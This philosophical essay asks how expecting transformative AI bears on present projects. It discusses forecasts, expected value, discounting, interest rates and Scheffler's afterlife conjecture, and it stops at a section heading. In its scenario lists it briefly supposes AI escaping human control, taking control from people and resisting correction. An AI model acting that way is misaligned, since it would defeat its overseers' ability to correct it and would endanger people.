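# What Is Owed to Present Projects When AI Is Expected to Transform the World

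## The question and the ideas it rests on

Many people expect artificial intelligence (AI) to change the world within years or decades, and some expect so large a change that they may never complete their present plans. *The transition* is the period in which AI changes the world so much that nobody can still assume that today's institutions, jobs and plans will continue. If most paid work disappeared between 2032 and 2038, for example, those years would be part of the transition. A *present project* is any undertaking that someone begins or continues before the transition, such as a job, a course of study, a charity, a work of art or the raising of a child. The moral question is how expecting a transition affects a person's reasons for carrying on with such projects. Most of the ideas for answering it come from debates older than AI, about how much the future matters, about promises and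 family ties, and about how much one person owes to everyone else.

In February 2025, a biologist in their thirties who works on cures for chronic lung diseases raised a version of the question on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who want to use evidence to do as much good as they can. In *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?* (2025), the biologist, who signs as ScienceMon, reported having followed AI closely for three years, with "neither the technical skills nor the policy conviction" to do anything about AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm. They then imagined superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) arriving soon. They reasoned that if it went horribly, they would not be around to help anyone in 2040, and if it went wonderfully, nobody in 2040 would need the help very badly. Both thoughts pushed them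 towards giving heavily to global health while they still could.

The biologist asked only about when to give, but the same two thoughts apply to medical research, which is slow. If a treatment first became available in 2040, there would be no patients left to treat in one scenario, and the disease might already be gone in the other.

The biologist had also signed a pledge to give at least 10% of earnings, for life or until retirement, to whichever organisations can most effectively use the money to improve lives (Giving What We Can, *Pledge to give*). Giving What We Can's *The 10% Pledge* listed 11,153 signatories in August 2026, all of whom had made this decades-long promise.

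*Preparing Effective Altruism for an AI-Transformed World*, a forum post of January 2025, notes that many people believe AI will be transformative but do not work on it because of personal fit, a lack of opportunity or their circumstances. In August 2026, Chris_Conrad (2026), a grantmaker who funds alternatives to meat, put the chance of transformative AI within one to six years at 50% or more. The post, *Non-AI Grantmakers Should Be Pricing In AGI Timelines More Than We Are*, asks what colleagues outside AI should do if they do not plan to switch fields. Others see little to decide. In *Are you living in accordance with your stated AI timelines?*, CyrilB (2025) put the title question to the same forum, and a university teacher answered that he would carry on as always, with his family and a job he loves, however long or short the time left.

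### Three questions in one

The biologist's situation raises three questions that are easy to confuse. Does a benefit in 2040 count for less than the same benefit today? Does ordinary work, such as lung research, still have a moral claim on the person doing it? And how much of their time, money and attachments may a person keep for themselves when so much is at stake for everyone?

Answering one of these questions doesn't necessarily settle the others. Someone may believe that a patient in 2040 matters as much as a patient today, but doubt that the cure will ever reach that patient. Even a person who is confident that the research will keep its value might wonder whether they should abandon it for something more urgent.

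*Do short AI timelines make other cause areas useless* (2025), by the Worldview Investigation Team at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, separates the claim that AI *undercuts* other work from the claim that AI *outweighs* it. AI undercuts a project if the project would achieve little or nothing because of what AI does. AI outweighs a project if the project would achieve everything its supporters hoped for, but the same effort would do more good if they spent it on AI. AI might undercut a ten-year plan to train radiographers if machines soon read every scan. It could not easily undercut a campaign that protects children from malaria next year, though someone could still think AI outweighs that campaign.

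### Catastrophe and abundance

People conclude that present work is pointless for two opposite reasons, both of which Rethink Priorities' team describes. In the hopeful case, AI that does what people want will solve the problems charities and researchers now work on, so nobody will need an anti-malaria charity once AI has eradicated malaria. In the grim case, AI that escapes human control will kill everyone or do something worse, and none of today's problems will matter afterwards. One doctor, replying to the question *How do AI timelines affect how you live your life?* on the forum LessWrong, wrote that advanced AI is "either going to fix everything or kill us all". Nate Soares, who expects catastrophe, and Elon Musk, who expects abundance, have both treated pensions as not worth saving for.

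People who expect catastrophe and people who expect abundance reach similar conclusions about present projects for different reasons. Those who expect catastrophe think a project's future beneficiaries will be gone, so the need will disappear unmet. Those who expect abundance think the beneficiaries will still be there but something else will meet their need, making the project redundant.

Whether AI brings catastrophe or abundance matters when judging anything other than work whose benefits come late. Suppose that a donor can save a child's life this year. If catastrophe comes in 2035, the gift gives the child about nine more years. If abundance comes in 2035, the gift may let the child live a long and healthy life. Two donors who agree that a project aimed at 2040 is pointless may therefore disagree about how much saving the child achieves, if one expects catastrophe and the other abundance.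 The prospect of catastrophe also gives people a reason to try to prevent it, while abundance that really is on its way requires no such effort.

One reader, Caleb Maresca, answered the biologist with a third possibility, in which AI displaces almost all human labour and leaves billions of people without work or savings. In that future, superintelligence has arrived without killing anyone, but people need help as badly as ever.

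### What is good for me and what I owe

*Prudence* concerns what is good for the person choosing, and *obligation* concerns what that person owes to particular people or to everyone. The LessWrong question just mentioned was about prudence. Its author set aside altruistic decisions such as taking up AI safety work, and asked how someone who expects transformative AI in 20 years should live "from a purely selfish perspective". The answers dealt with savings, health, travel and love affairs.

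In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations*, Thomas Nagel shows that if something is in Jones's interest and against Smith's, Jones has a prudential reason to want it to happen and Smith has the same kind of reason to want it not to. Obligations differ because a person can have one that goes against their own interest. A teacher who expects the transition within five years might be prudent to resign in March and see the world, but whether that is all right also depends on what the teacher owes the pupils who sit their examinations in June. Expecting the transition may thus change what it is wise for someone to do without changing what they owe, or the other way round.

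A second distinction separates the permitted from the required. An act is permitted if it would not be wrong to do it, and required if it would be wrong not to. Acts that are permitted but not required are optional, and some optional acts are *supererogatory*, meaning they go beyond the call of duty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) gives the example of a borrower who has to return a friend's car by noon. Returning it on time is required. To extend the example, washing it first would be a kindness, but nobody could complain if the borrower didn't. Much confusion about present projects comes from mixing up these categories. A person can accept that it would be better to retrain for AI safety while rejecting the claim that it would be wrong not to.

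### Outcomes, duties and expected value

The size of the gap between the best act and the required act depends on one's moral theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* defines consequentialism as the view that moral properties such as rightness depend only on consequences. In the classic version, the right act is the one that brings about the most good overall, counting everyone equally. On this version, the biologist should stay in the laboratory if and only if no other option would do more good.

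Other philosophers believe in duties that do not depend on outcomes, a view called *deontology*. *Duties of special relationship* (McNaughton and Rawling, 2011) gives the standard example: many deontologists hold that a person should sometimes keep a promise even though breaking it would do more good. Classic consequentialists care about promises only because of what happens when people break them, such as the disappointment and the loss of trust.

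Nobody knows the consequences in advance, and with AI the uncertainty is very large. The usual tool is *expected value*. One lists the possible outcomes, multiplies the value of each by its probability, and adds up the results. Take invented figures for a lung drug. Suppose that it has a 20% chance of working, and that if it works it will help 10,000 patients in the 2040s. Its expected value is

0.2 × 10,000 = 2,000 patients helped.

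Now suppose a 60% chance that the transition comes first, and that the drug then helps nobody. Only the remaining 40% counts, and the figure falls to

0.4 × 0.2 × 10,000 = 800 patients helped.

The figure of 800 people is an average over the possible outcomes. It is useful for comparing options, even though the drug will never help exactly 800 people. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) applies the same method to efforts to make AI go well. It weights the impact a strategy would have under each possible arrival date by the probability of that date.

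An act's expected value can differ from the value of its actual outcome. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alice buys a runaway teenager a bus ticket home, and the bus crashes and kills the teenager. Some consequentialists say that Alice acted wrongly but is not to blame; others say that she acted rightly, because she could not have foreseen the crash. The encyclopedia article *Consequentialism* (2020) describes a way to combine these views, in which the goal is the best actual outcome and the means of reaching it is to aim for the best expected outcome. Someone deciding about a present project has only the expected outcome to use, so a researcher who chose sensibly in 2026 will not have chosen badly just because the transition came in 2029.

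### The weight of later benefits

*Discounting* means counting a later benefit for less than an equal earlier one. A health ministry discounts if it treats 100 patients cured in 2040 as equivalent to 60 cured today. It may do so because, for example, the later cures might never happen, or the later patients might be richer and better able to look after themselves. *Pure time preference* means discounting a benefit only because it comes later. Someone has it if they would rather spare one stranger a day of pain now than spare another stranger two such days in ten years, even though both benefits are certain and the two people are alike in every other way.

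The same issue arises within a single life. *Internal and external reasons* (Harrison and Craig, 1998) contrasts two philosophers' views on it. Henry Sidgwick thought reason requires a person to value all times of their life equally. Bernard Williams thought a person has reason to care about their distant future as much as their near future only if they happen to have that sort of prudent character.

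Two more quantities concern the transition itself. The *hazard rate* is the chance per year that the transition arrives, given that it has not arrived yet. At a constant hazard rate of 5%, the chance of no transition is 95% over one year and 0.95 × 0.95, or a little over 90%, over two. The *carry-over share* is the fraction of a project's benefit that would survive the transition. If a language course would have given a student 1,000 hours of pleasure in the years after the transition, and she would still get 300 of them in the transformed world, the carry-over share of that benefit is 0.3. The second calculation for the lung drug used a share of zero, which is assumed in both the catastrophe and abundance cases.

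How much the distant future matters also depends on whose good counts. *Longtermism* is the view that effects on the far future are a key moral priority, and its strong version is that they matter most. A longtermist might value an asteroid-deflection programme mainly for the many generations who could live if it works, and only a little for the people it protects this century. On a *person-affecting view*, an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway. If a couple decide not to have a child who would have been happy, someone who holds this view will say that the happiness the child would have had doesn't count against the decision, because there is no child for whom it is worse.

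### The claims on one life

The *demandingness* of a moral theory is how much living by it would require a person to give up for others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone whose old shoes are dirty but serviceable. A new pair costs $100, which a charity could use to save a life. If it is wrong to do anything but the best, then it is wrong to buy the shoes, and it is also wrong to watch television on most evenings.

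A *prerogative* is a moral permission to give one's own interests more weight than an impartial count would. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007), referring to Samuel Scheffler, describes such permissions as covering acts that are all right even though some alternative would produce more good. An amateur violinist relies on a prerogative when she practises on Saturday even though an extra shift at a food bank would do more good.

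Unlike prerogatives, which leave a person free, *special obligations* are duties that a person owes to particular people because of a promise, role or relationship. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts them with duties owed to everyone. For example, anyone who sees someone poison a stranger's drink in a bar ought to warn the stranger. But the duty to remind a friend that she has given up alcohol for Lent falls only on someone who has promised to remind her, and the promise is part of the reason for the duty.

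A *ground project* is Williams's term for a commitment that gives a person reason to go on living. *The Problem of Rational Final Ends*, a study of his work, adds that such a commitment carries the person into the future and may conflict radically with morality. It need not be selfish and can even demand self-sacrifice. A composer who could not say what her life was for without music has a ground project, and so might a doctor who has given thirty years to one clinic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams*, Williams worried that moral theorising can alienate people from their deepest values and life-projects. The biologist did not say whether lung research is a ground project or a worthwhile job that another could replace.

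## Stating what change is expected and how likely it is

The claim that "AI will change everything" is compatible with almost any decision because it does not specify what will change, by when or how likely the change is. A lung researcher who believes it could resign because machines will soon do the research, work faster because time is short, or carry on because she cannot tell which of her plans AI will disrupt. The claim also hides disagreement, since one person may use it to mean the end of office work, another the end of disease and a third human extinction.

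A claim such as "There is a 20% chance that by 2036 most people will be unable to earn a living" is more useful, even if it is wrong, because readers can compare it with forecasts, argue for a lower number and use it in an expected-value calculation like the one for the lung drug.

### Five outcomes

For most projects, giving probabilities to five outcomes is enough. The probabilities cover the project's life, from its start until its last benefits arrive, so the same person may give different odds for a two-year course and a thirty-year plantation. Those below are the invented estimates of an imaginary charity's board, which is deciding what kind of secondary school to build for pupils who will attend between 2030 and 2045.

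| Outcome | What happens during the project's life | The board's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Little change | People work, study and fall ill much as they do now, with better software | 30% |
| Large but familiar change | Whole industries change, as they did with electricity, but most people still live by working | 25% |
| Abundance | AI meets nearly everyone's needs at very little cost | 10% |
| Mass loss of work | Machines do almost all paid work, and how well people live depends on the capital they own or on what others give them | 20% |
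| Catastrophe | AI kills most people or permanently takes control away from them | 15% |

The board's 45% for a transition combines the chances of abundance, mass loss of work and catastrophe. That total is too coarse to base a decision on, because pupils might badly need a school after a mass loss of work, but no school will help them after a catastrophe.

The economists Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, derive such probabilities from a tree of four questions. Does transformative AI arrive, meaning AI that lets unaided machines do every economically valuable task better than people? Does it take over the most important decisions? Do its goals conflict with human flourishing? If they do not at first, will it resist correction when they later go wrong? Putting 50% on every answer gives

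- more of the same: 0.5 = 50%
- faster growth with people in charge: 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%
- abundance: 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 6%
- catastrophe: the remaining 19%.

In another of their illustrations, catastrophe has almost the same probability, about 20%, but transformative AI is certain to arrive and "more of the same" has no chance. Two people can therefore agree about the risk of catastrophe but disagree completely about whether ordinary life will otherwise continue. Growiec and Prettner's tree has no separate branch for mass job loss. If machines can do every job while people remain in charge, life could be comfortable or desperate, depending on who owns the machines.

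### What the forecasters are forecasting

Most forecasts concern *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), roughly AI that can do most mental work as well as people can. Definitions vary, and some forecasters give none. Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that the *State of AI Report 2026*, an investor's annual survey of the field, predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI, which makes the prediction hard to mark right or wrong.

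The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a demanding definition of the AI system it forecasts. The system must be on sale, cost no more than five times as much as human labour, and outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. In a survey of April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% probability that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median year for it is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting world events, gave a median of 2047.

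The panel also forecast how large AI's effects will be in 2040, on a scale where credit cards are level 7, electricity is 8, agriculture is 9 and the rise of humans is 10. On average, experts gave 35% to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10, which leaves 30% for anything smaller. In terms of the five outcomes, that is about 30% for little change, 35% for large but familiar change and 35% for the other three together. The scale measures only the size of the effects, so we can't use it to divide that last 35% between abundance, mass loss of work and catastrophe.

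A list of possible outcomes must cover every case. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) criticises an earlier question that offered the panel slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for 2030. It argues that even the slow scenario described AI that was close to AGI or had already reached it, so an expert who expected less progress had no matching scenario to choose.

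The AI Futures Project, known for its scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts narrower milestones. One is the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August he gave even odds that a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029. At that point, a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than employ the best human ones without AI.

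In November the group moved its forecast dates much closer. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect the Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027, and they give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

Their main reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which measures what AI systems can do, spent 11 weeks examining the AI company Anthropic and estimated that its models were improving about twice as fast as before. It tentatively attributed 80% of the speed-up to AI. In Lifland and colleagues' most aggressive earlier model, the chance of AI having such a large effect by then was less than 4%.

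The evidence is weaker than the headline figure suggests. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 with other companies' models included. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that human researchers still control the process. Predicting automated office work within 14 months from this evidence requires a good deal of extrapolation. The commentator Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that the evidence points to earlier dates but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

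### From a forecast to a yearly chance

"40% by 2050" and "50% by 2032" are hard to compare until someone converts them into hazard rates. If *P* is the chance of arrival within *n* years, and the chance per year *h* stays constant, then

(1 − *h*)ⁿ = 1 − *P*.

The left side is the chance of getting through *n* years in a row without an arrival. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts give 80% to AGI this century and, if it comes, even odds that it comes by 2050. Multiplying these gives

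0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, or a 40% chance by 2050.

The survey took place 24 years before 2050, so (1 − *h*)²⁴ = 0.6, and *h* is about 0.021, or 2% a year. (Multiplying two medians gives only a rough figure for the panel as a whole.)

Growiec and Prettner report that in April 2026 the median forecast for transformative AI on the forecasting site Metaculus was 2032. A 50% chance of arrival within six years means that (1 − *h*)⁶ = 0.5, where *h* is the yearly chance of arrival, assumed constant, so *h* is about 11%. Dividing 50% by six would give about 8%, which is too low because each year's chance applies only if transformative AI has not yet arrived.

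| Forecast | What arrives | Probability | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AGI | 40% by 2050 | 2% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Effects at least as large as agriculture's | 35% by 2040 | 3% |
| Metaculus, in Growiec and Prettner | Transformative AI | 50% by 2032 | 11% |
| Kokotajlo in August, in Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI Researcher | 50% before 2029 | 25% |
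| Lifland and colleagues in November | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 | 31–60% |

A constant rate is a simplification. The experts gave a 25% chance by 2039, which, again multiplied by 0.8, implies a rate of 1.7% a year until then and 2.6% a year from 2039 to 2050. The lower, earlier rate applies to a five-year project.

Anyone who uses the last row has to account for the chance of a slowdown, which Lifland and colleagues leave out. Suppose someone accepts a 50% chance of arrival before 2028 if nobody intervenes, but thinks there is a 40% chance that governments or companies will delay it past that date. That person's overall estimate for arrival before 2028 should be 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%.

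### Why AGI is not yet the transition

Most rows of the table concern what AI will be able to do. The transition is the change in institutions, jobs and plans, which may take longer. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. AI's abilities had advanced faster than most of the forecasts predicted, but Todd found no large effects on economic output or employment, which is what most forecasters had expected.

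Growiec and Prettner explain part of this delay by noting that firms may have to reorganise their work before they benefit from AI, and that productivity can stagnate or even fall while they do so. They also set a somewhat higher threshold for transformative AI than for AGI, because transformative AI must be widely useful in the economy. They note that some prominent people already claim that AGI exists, although its transformative economic effects have yet to come.

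A delay between AGI and the transition it causes lowers the annual hazard rate considerably. Suppose that AGI has even odds of arriving by 2032 and that institutions take five more years to change beyond recognition. The transition then has even odds of arriving by 2037. Its hazard rate from 2026 to 2037 averages 6% a year, compared with 11% a year for AGI itself up to 2032, and most of the risk falls late in the period.

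The transition could also come before AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a 35% chance that AI's effects would be at least as large as agriculture's by 2040, while their answers about AGI imply only about a 20% chance of it by 2039. The comparison is loose because one figure is an average and the other rests on medians, but AI could plausibly upend society without beating top professionals in every occupation. Zvi distinguishes between the date a system exists, the date it affects the physical world, and the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the course of events. Daily life might still look quite ordinary when that point passes.

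### What interest rates suggest

Investors lose money when they misjudge the future, so market prices offer a check on forecasters. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that real interest rates (rates after inflation) would be high if people expected transformative AI soon, whether they expected it to go well or badly. People who expect to be either far richer or dead by 2040 have little reason to save, and those who expect to be richer also have good reason to borrow. With few savers and many borrowers, interest rates must rise until enough people are willing to lend.

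A standard formula makes the argument precise:

*r* = *ρ* + *m* + *θg*.

Here *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is pure time preference, *m* is the yearly chance of extinction, *g* is expected growth in consumption, and *θ* measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. With *ρ* at 1%, no risk of extinction, *θ* at 1 and expected growth of 2%, the real interest rate is 3%. If people expected growth of 20%, it would be 21%. If they expected growth of 2% and a 5% yearly chance of extinction, it would be 8%.

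Real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low when Chow and colleagues wrote their forum post. From this they concluded that either transformative AI is unlikely within 30 to 50 years or markets are radically underestimating how soon it will come. By November 2023 they had turned the post into an academic paper with new evidence.

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" can take different forms, which affect interest rates differently. If growth meant only more meals and bigger houses, people would borrow now because an extra pound would matter less to them in 2045. But if growth brought a treatment that halted ageing, a pound in 2045 might be worth more to its owner than a pound today, and people would save, which would hold rates down.

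The catastrophe half of the argument is weaker still. A person who thinks there is a 70% chance of extinction by 2040 has to repay a loan in the other 30% of cases, and may sensibly plan for the futures in which money matters. An investor who bets on extinction also can't collect if it happens, so pessimists who are right have no easy way to profit from moving the price.

The prospect of mass job loss also makes interest rates harder to interpret. Anyone who expects wages to disappear has a strong reason to own capital beforehand, because the machines' earnings will go to the owners of capital. They might accept a lower return on productive assets, even while lenders demanded a higher one on loans. Low interest rates are still some evidence that most investors did not expect a transition within a few decades. But they reveal little about how investors have reacted to the news of 2026, and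 someone who already has good reasons to expect AI soon can answer that the market is wrong.

### The end that did not come in 1844

A familiar argument against all these forecasts is that every generation has wrongly expected the end. The Millerites are a standard example. William Miller, a farmer and Baptist preacher in New York State, calculated from the Book of Daniel that Christ would return in about 1843. When that period passed, many of his followers settled on 22 October 1844. As the day approached, some farmers left their crops in the fields, and some shopkeepers closed their shops and gave away their goods. Nothing happened, and some believers had to rely on charity through the winter. Historians now doubt the more colourful stories, such as believers waiting on rooftops in white robes, but some believers did suffer these losses.

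The episode is good evidence that sincere and widely shared conviction can be a very poor guide to what will happen. It also shows how badly people can choose even given their own assumptions. Harvesting would have taken a farmer some days' work, and not harvesting could have left him without food for the winter. He should have harvested unless he was virtually certain of the date or thought harvesting would betray his faith.

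However, one weakness of using the record of failed predictions as an argument about AI is that some predicted transformations did happen. Handloom weavers in England feared that machines would destroy their trade, and machines did. Farming and industry each changed how almost everyone lived. Anyone who counts only religious prophecies and nuclear scares will find only failures because they have left out the successes.

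The other weakness is that if humanity had died out after an earlier prediction, nobody would be here to make the argument, so survivors would see an unbroken run of failures whatever the risk had been. This objection applies only to predictions of extinction, since people would have lived to record whether predictions of abundance or mass unemployment came true. It also removes one reason for calm without giving any reason to expect a catastrophe.

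So we have to judge the forecasts on their own evidence. Miller's followers could not test the date before it arrived, whereas AI forecasters make intermediate predictions that others can score. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers in which the median date for AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. AI appears to have solved one in September 2026, though mathematicians have not yet formally validated the result. Someone who dismissed AI forecasts as the latest doomsday prophecy would have been more wrong about AI's abilities than someone who believed them. But the forecasters have had no comparable success in predicting whether ordinary life is about to end.

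### Planning on one outcome or one date

The charity's board thinks little change is the likeliest outcome. If it plans only for that, it will be planning for something it gives a 70% chance of not happening. Suppose that it is choosing between a school that trains bookkeepers and a general school with a clinic and a public hall. On some scale of benefit, the training school is worth 100 with little change, 40 with large but familiar change and nothing otherwise. The general school is worth 80 in each of those two cases, 10 with abundance, 80 with mass loss of work and nothing after a catastrophe. With the board's probabilities, the expected values are

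training school: 0.3 × 100 + 0.25 × 40 = 40

general school: 0.3 × 80 + 0.25 × 80 + 0.1 × 10 + 0.2 × 80 = 61.

The training school is better in the most likely case but much worse overall. Zvi reasons the same way about dates. He thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than superintelligence in 2027 would allow, or if it fails should superintelligence take longer.

Treating one forecaster's date as fact is as risky as planning for only one outcome. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that Kokotajlo and his co-authors had moved their forecast for autonomous coding from 2027 to the early 2030s, and now expected superintelligence in 2034. Within a year the same group was forecasting a Superhuman AI Researcher for 2027. They were right to change their minds as the evidence changed. But a student who had chosen a seven-year course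 because she took 2034 as settled would have relied on a date the group soon abandoned. Even at the time, a median of 2034 meant that superintelligence was as likely to arrive after that date as before it.

A better method is to average several forecasters' probabilities, weighted by how much one trusts each. If we treat the three yearly rates of 2%, 11% and 45% (the last from the middle of Lifland and colleagues' range) as forecasts of the same event and trust them equally, the chances of arrival within five years are about 10%, 44% and 95%, which average to 50%. If two years pass without arrival, the 45% forecast has done worst and deserves less trust. Reweighting the three by how well each predicted those two years lowers the average chance for the following year from 19% to 12%.

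## Judging whether a project would keep its point

After assigning probabilities to the five outcomes, people still have to work out what their project would be worth in each. The earlier calculation for the lung drug assumed that the drug would help nobody after the transition. Whether that is right depends on where a project's value comes from. Philosophers have examined this most closely by imagining that humanity has no future.

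### Thirty days after your death

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler (2012) uses "afterlife" to mean the lives that other people lead after one's own death. In *The Afterlife*, he asks his listeners to suppose that they will live out a normal lifespan, but that a giant asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. Although the asteroid would not shorten their own lives, Scheffler doubts that many people would be indifferent, or that they would calmly weigh the end of all joy against the end of all suffering. He thinks most would feel dismay, and that much of what they do would matter less to them. They would see weaker reasons for doing it, care less about whether it went well, and begin to doubt that it was worth doing.

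Scheffler's main example is cancer research. A cure may be decades away, and even one discovered tomorrow would help patients only until the asteroid struck. People understandably give up on a goal they cannot reach, but Scheffler finds it surprising that researchers happily work towards cures they expect to arrive only after their own death. The point of their work therefore depends on other people's survival rather than their own.

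The asteroid would also kill the person's children and friends, and horror at their deaths could hide every other reaction. Scheffler therefore adds a second case from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which everyone has become infertile and no one has been born for more than 25 years. Nobody has to die early in this case, but no one will come after the people now alive. James describes an apathetic society whose government opens pornography shops because people are losing interest even in sex. Scheffler does not insist on every detail, but he finds it plausible that people would lose confidence in the value of many of their activities. He calls this assumption the *afterlife conjecture*.

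### What seems to depend on a future

Scheffler thinks the loss would extend well beyond medicine. Novelists and scholars work for readers, some of whom are not yet born. People who teach a craft or keep up a religious custom usually want it to outlast them, and people who campaign for a small nation want it to flourish after they die. If humanity were about to die out, all these people would know that their hopes would fail.

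Scheffler is more tentative about pleasures such as reading a good novel or eating an excellent meal. He says nobody can be sure they would offer the same rewards if there were no future generations, even though they don't require any. People value these pleasures as parts of a good life, and he suspects that their idea of a good life assumes a place in a long chain of generations.

Some things would clearly still matter if humanity had no future. A person in severe pain would still want it to stop. Friendship would probably matter too, perhaps more than before, though friends usually have interests outside the friendship and might lose those. Games are a stranger exception, because a Monopoly player who wants a hotel on her property already knows that the hotel has no importance outside the game, and news of human extinction cannot make it more pointless.

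This describes how people would feel, and they could be wrong. Scheffler imagines an all-powerful being who offers to restore people's enthusiasm, either by giving humanity back its future or by giving them a drug that makes them falsely believe it has one. Few would think the two offers equally good, which suggests that people think the value of their activities depends on humanity having a future, not just on believing it has one. Scheffler admits they might still be mistaken. He thinks a cancer researcher would be right to see less value in her work, but he is less sure about a historian who loses faith in his study of Bulgarian military history.

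Similarly, someone who reads an alarming AI forecast may lose heart for their work, but this does not show that the work has lost its point. They may also be grieving for other people. Michael Cholbi (2015), in *Time, Value, and Collective Immortality*, points out that someone may dread extinction because of what the last generation would suffer. That suffering is a reason for distress, but it doesn't justify giving up work such as teaching children to read.

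### Would people be right to lose heart?

Susan Wolf thinks they should recover. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Death and the Afterlife*, she replies to Scheffler that the news would be disorienting at first, but people would have no good reason not to "snap out of it" in time. They could still make beautiful things, become wiser and help each other. In the film *Annie Hall*, the boy Alvy Singer refuses to do his homework because the universe will one day break apart. Scheffler thinks Alvy might have a point if the end were coming soon after his own death, but Wolf thinks he should do his homework even then.

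Wolf is surely right about helping. An infertile world would still contain hungry, lonely and injured people, and the last of them might live for another eighty years. Scheffler's own example also looks weaker when the researcher is young. If a researcher aged 30 found a cancer cure at 40 and died at 85, the cure could help patients for 45 years before the asteroid arrived. His claim that the benefits would last only a very short time fits a researcher near the end of her life much better.

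Creative work is harder to judge. Harry Frankfurt, another of Scheffler's critics, thinks that painting a marvellous picture could satisfy the artist even if nobody were left to admire it. Roman Altshuler, in *Bootstrapping the Afterlife*, answers that people can value an activity and still have no motive to do more of it. He imagines Frankfurt alone on an island with a quill and a scroll, knowing that the sea will swallow the island soon after his death, and doubts that Frankfurt would spend his days writing philosophy. Good work takes hard labour, and an audience's approval is part of what makes it an achievement.

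The island is a useful test, but people will give different answers. Someone who would write the poem anyway has less to fear from losing an audience than someone who wouldn't. Altshuler admits that the island removes living readers as well as future ones. He replies that a writer also needs lasting approval, because otherwise her work might only have suited a passing fashion.

Avram Hiller (2023), in *Valuing the “Afterlife”*, doubts that James's story supports Scheffler. In the novel, people hoard goods because no younger generation will look after them when they are old, and their hoarding helps to break down society. In the film, a child is born at the end but the fighting goes on. Scheffler had anticipated part of this objection by asking what would happen if robots guaranteed the last generation's comfort. He finds it incredible that people would then accept the end calmly. He may be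 right, but he is guessing how people would feel.

Hiller mainly disputes Scheffler's further claim that, in some respects, the existence of future strangers matters more to people than their own survival. Suppose a traveller sets off across a desert with a dozen apples and a dozen oranges. She can survive losing the apples while she still has the oranges. Losing the oranges afterwards would kill her, but this does not make oranges more valuable than apples. Similarly, people may bear their own deaths because others will live after them, and find it unbearable that nobody will, but this does not show which they value more. Hiller's criticism is convincing, but a project can depend on future people even if its owner doesn't value them above herself.

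### Johnston's Ponzi objection

A Ponzi scheme pays its earlier investors with money from later ones, and it collapses when no new investors arrive. Mark Johnston, writing in the Boston Review, argues that value would work like this if a life could be worthwhile only when worthwhile lives came after it. The last generation would have no successors, so their lives would not be worthwhile. Their parents' lives would then not be worthwhile either, and so on back to the first human beings. Since humanity will end some day, nobody's life would ever have been worthwhile.

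Johnston isn't sure that Scheffler would accept the premise. But Scheffler does say that without a future the idea of things mattering would be insecure, and Johnston doubts that Scheffler can require only that there be a future. A future in which Mafia-like families fought each other across the galaxy would be as demoralising as no future, so people would seem to need those who come after them to live good lives, not just to exist. Johnston avoids this problem by denying that what matters now depends on the future. He holds that eating, conversation, music, raising children and helping people in distress bring a joy that is legitimate whatever happens later.

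The argument defeats the view that *all* value comes from later generations. It does not touch the view that some does. Suppose that each generation's activities are worth 60 on their own, plus 40% of whatever the next generation's activities are worth:

- last generation: 60
- their parents: 60 + 0.4 × 60 = 84
- their grandparents: 60 + 0.4 × 84 = 93.6.

Further back the figure approaches 100. Nothing collapses, because the 60 never depended on anybody later. If the 60 were zero, every line would be zero, and this is the case that Johnston rules out. The invented figures also suggest why Alvy is funny. An end in the next generation would cost a great deal, while one ten generations later would cost less than a hundredth of 1%. (Scheffler explains our calm about the distant end differently, by saying that nobody really knows how to think about billions of years.)

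Projects differ in how much of their value depends on later generations. An evening with friends hardly depends on them at all, while a programme to breed disease-resistant oaks gets almost all of its value from them. Johnston's argument does not help the person who runs the oak programme.

### Timmerman's replacement projects

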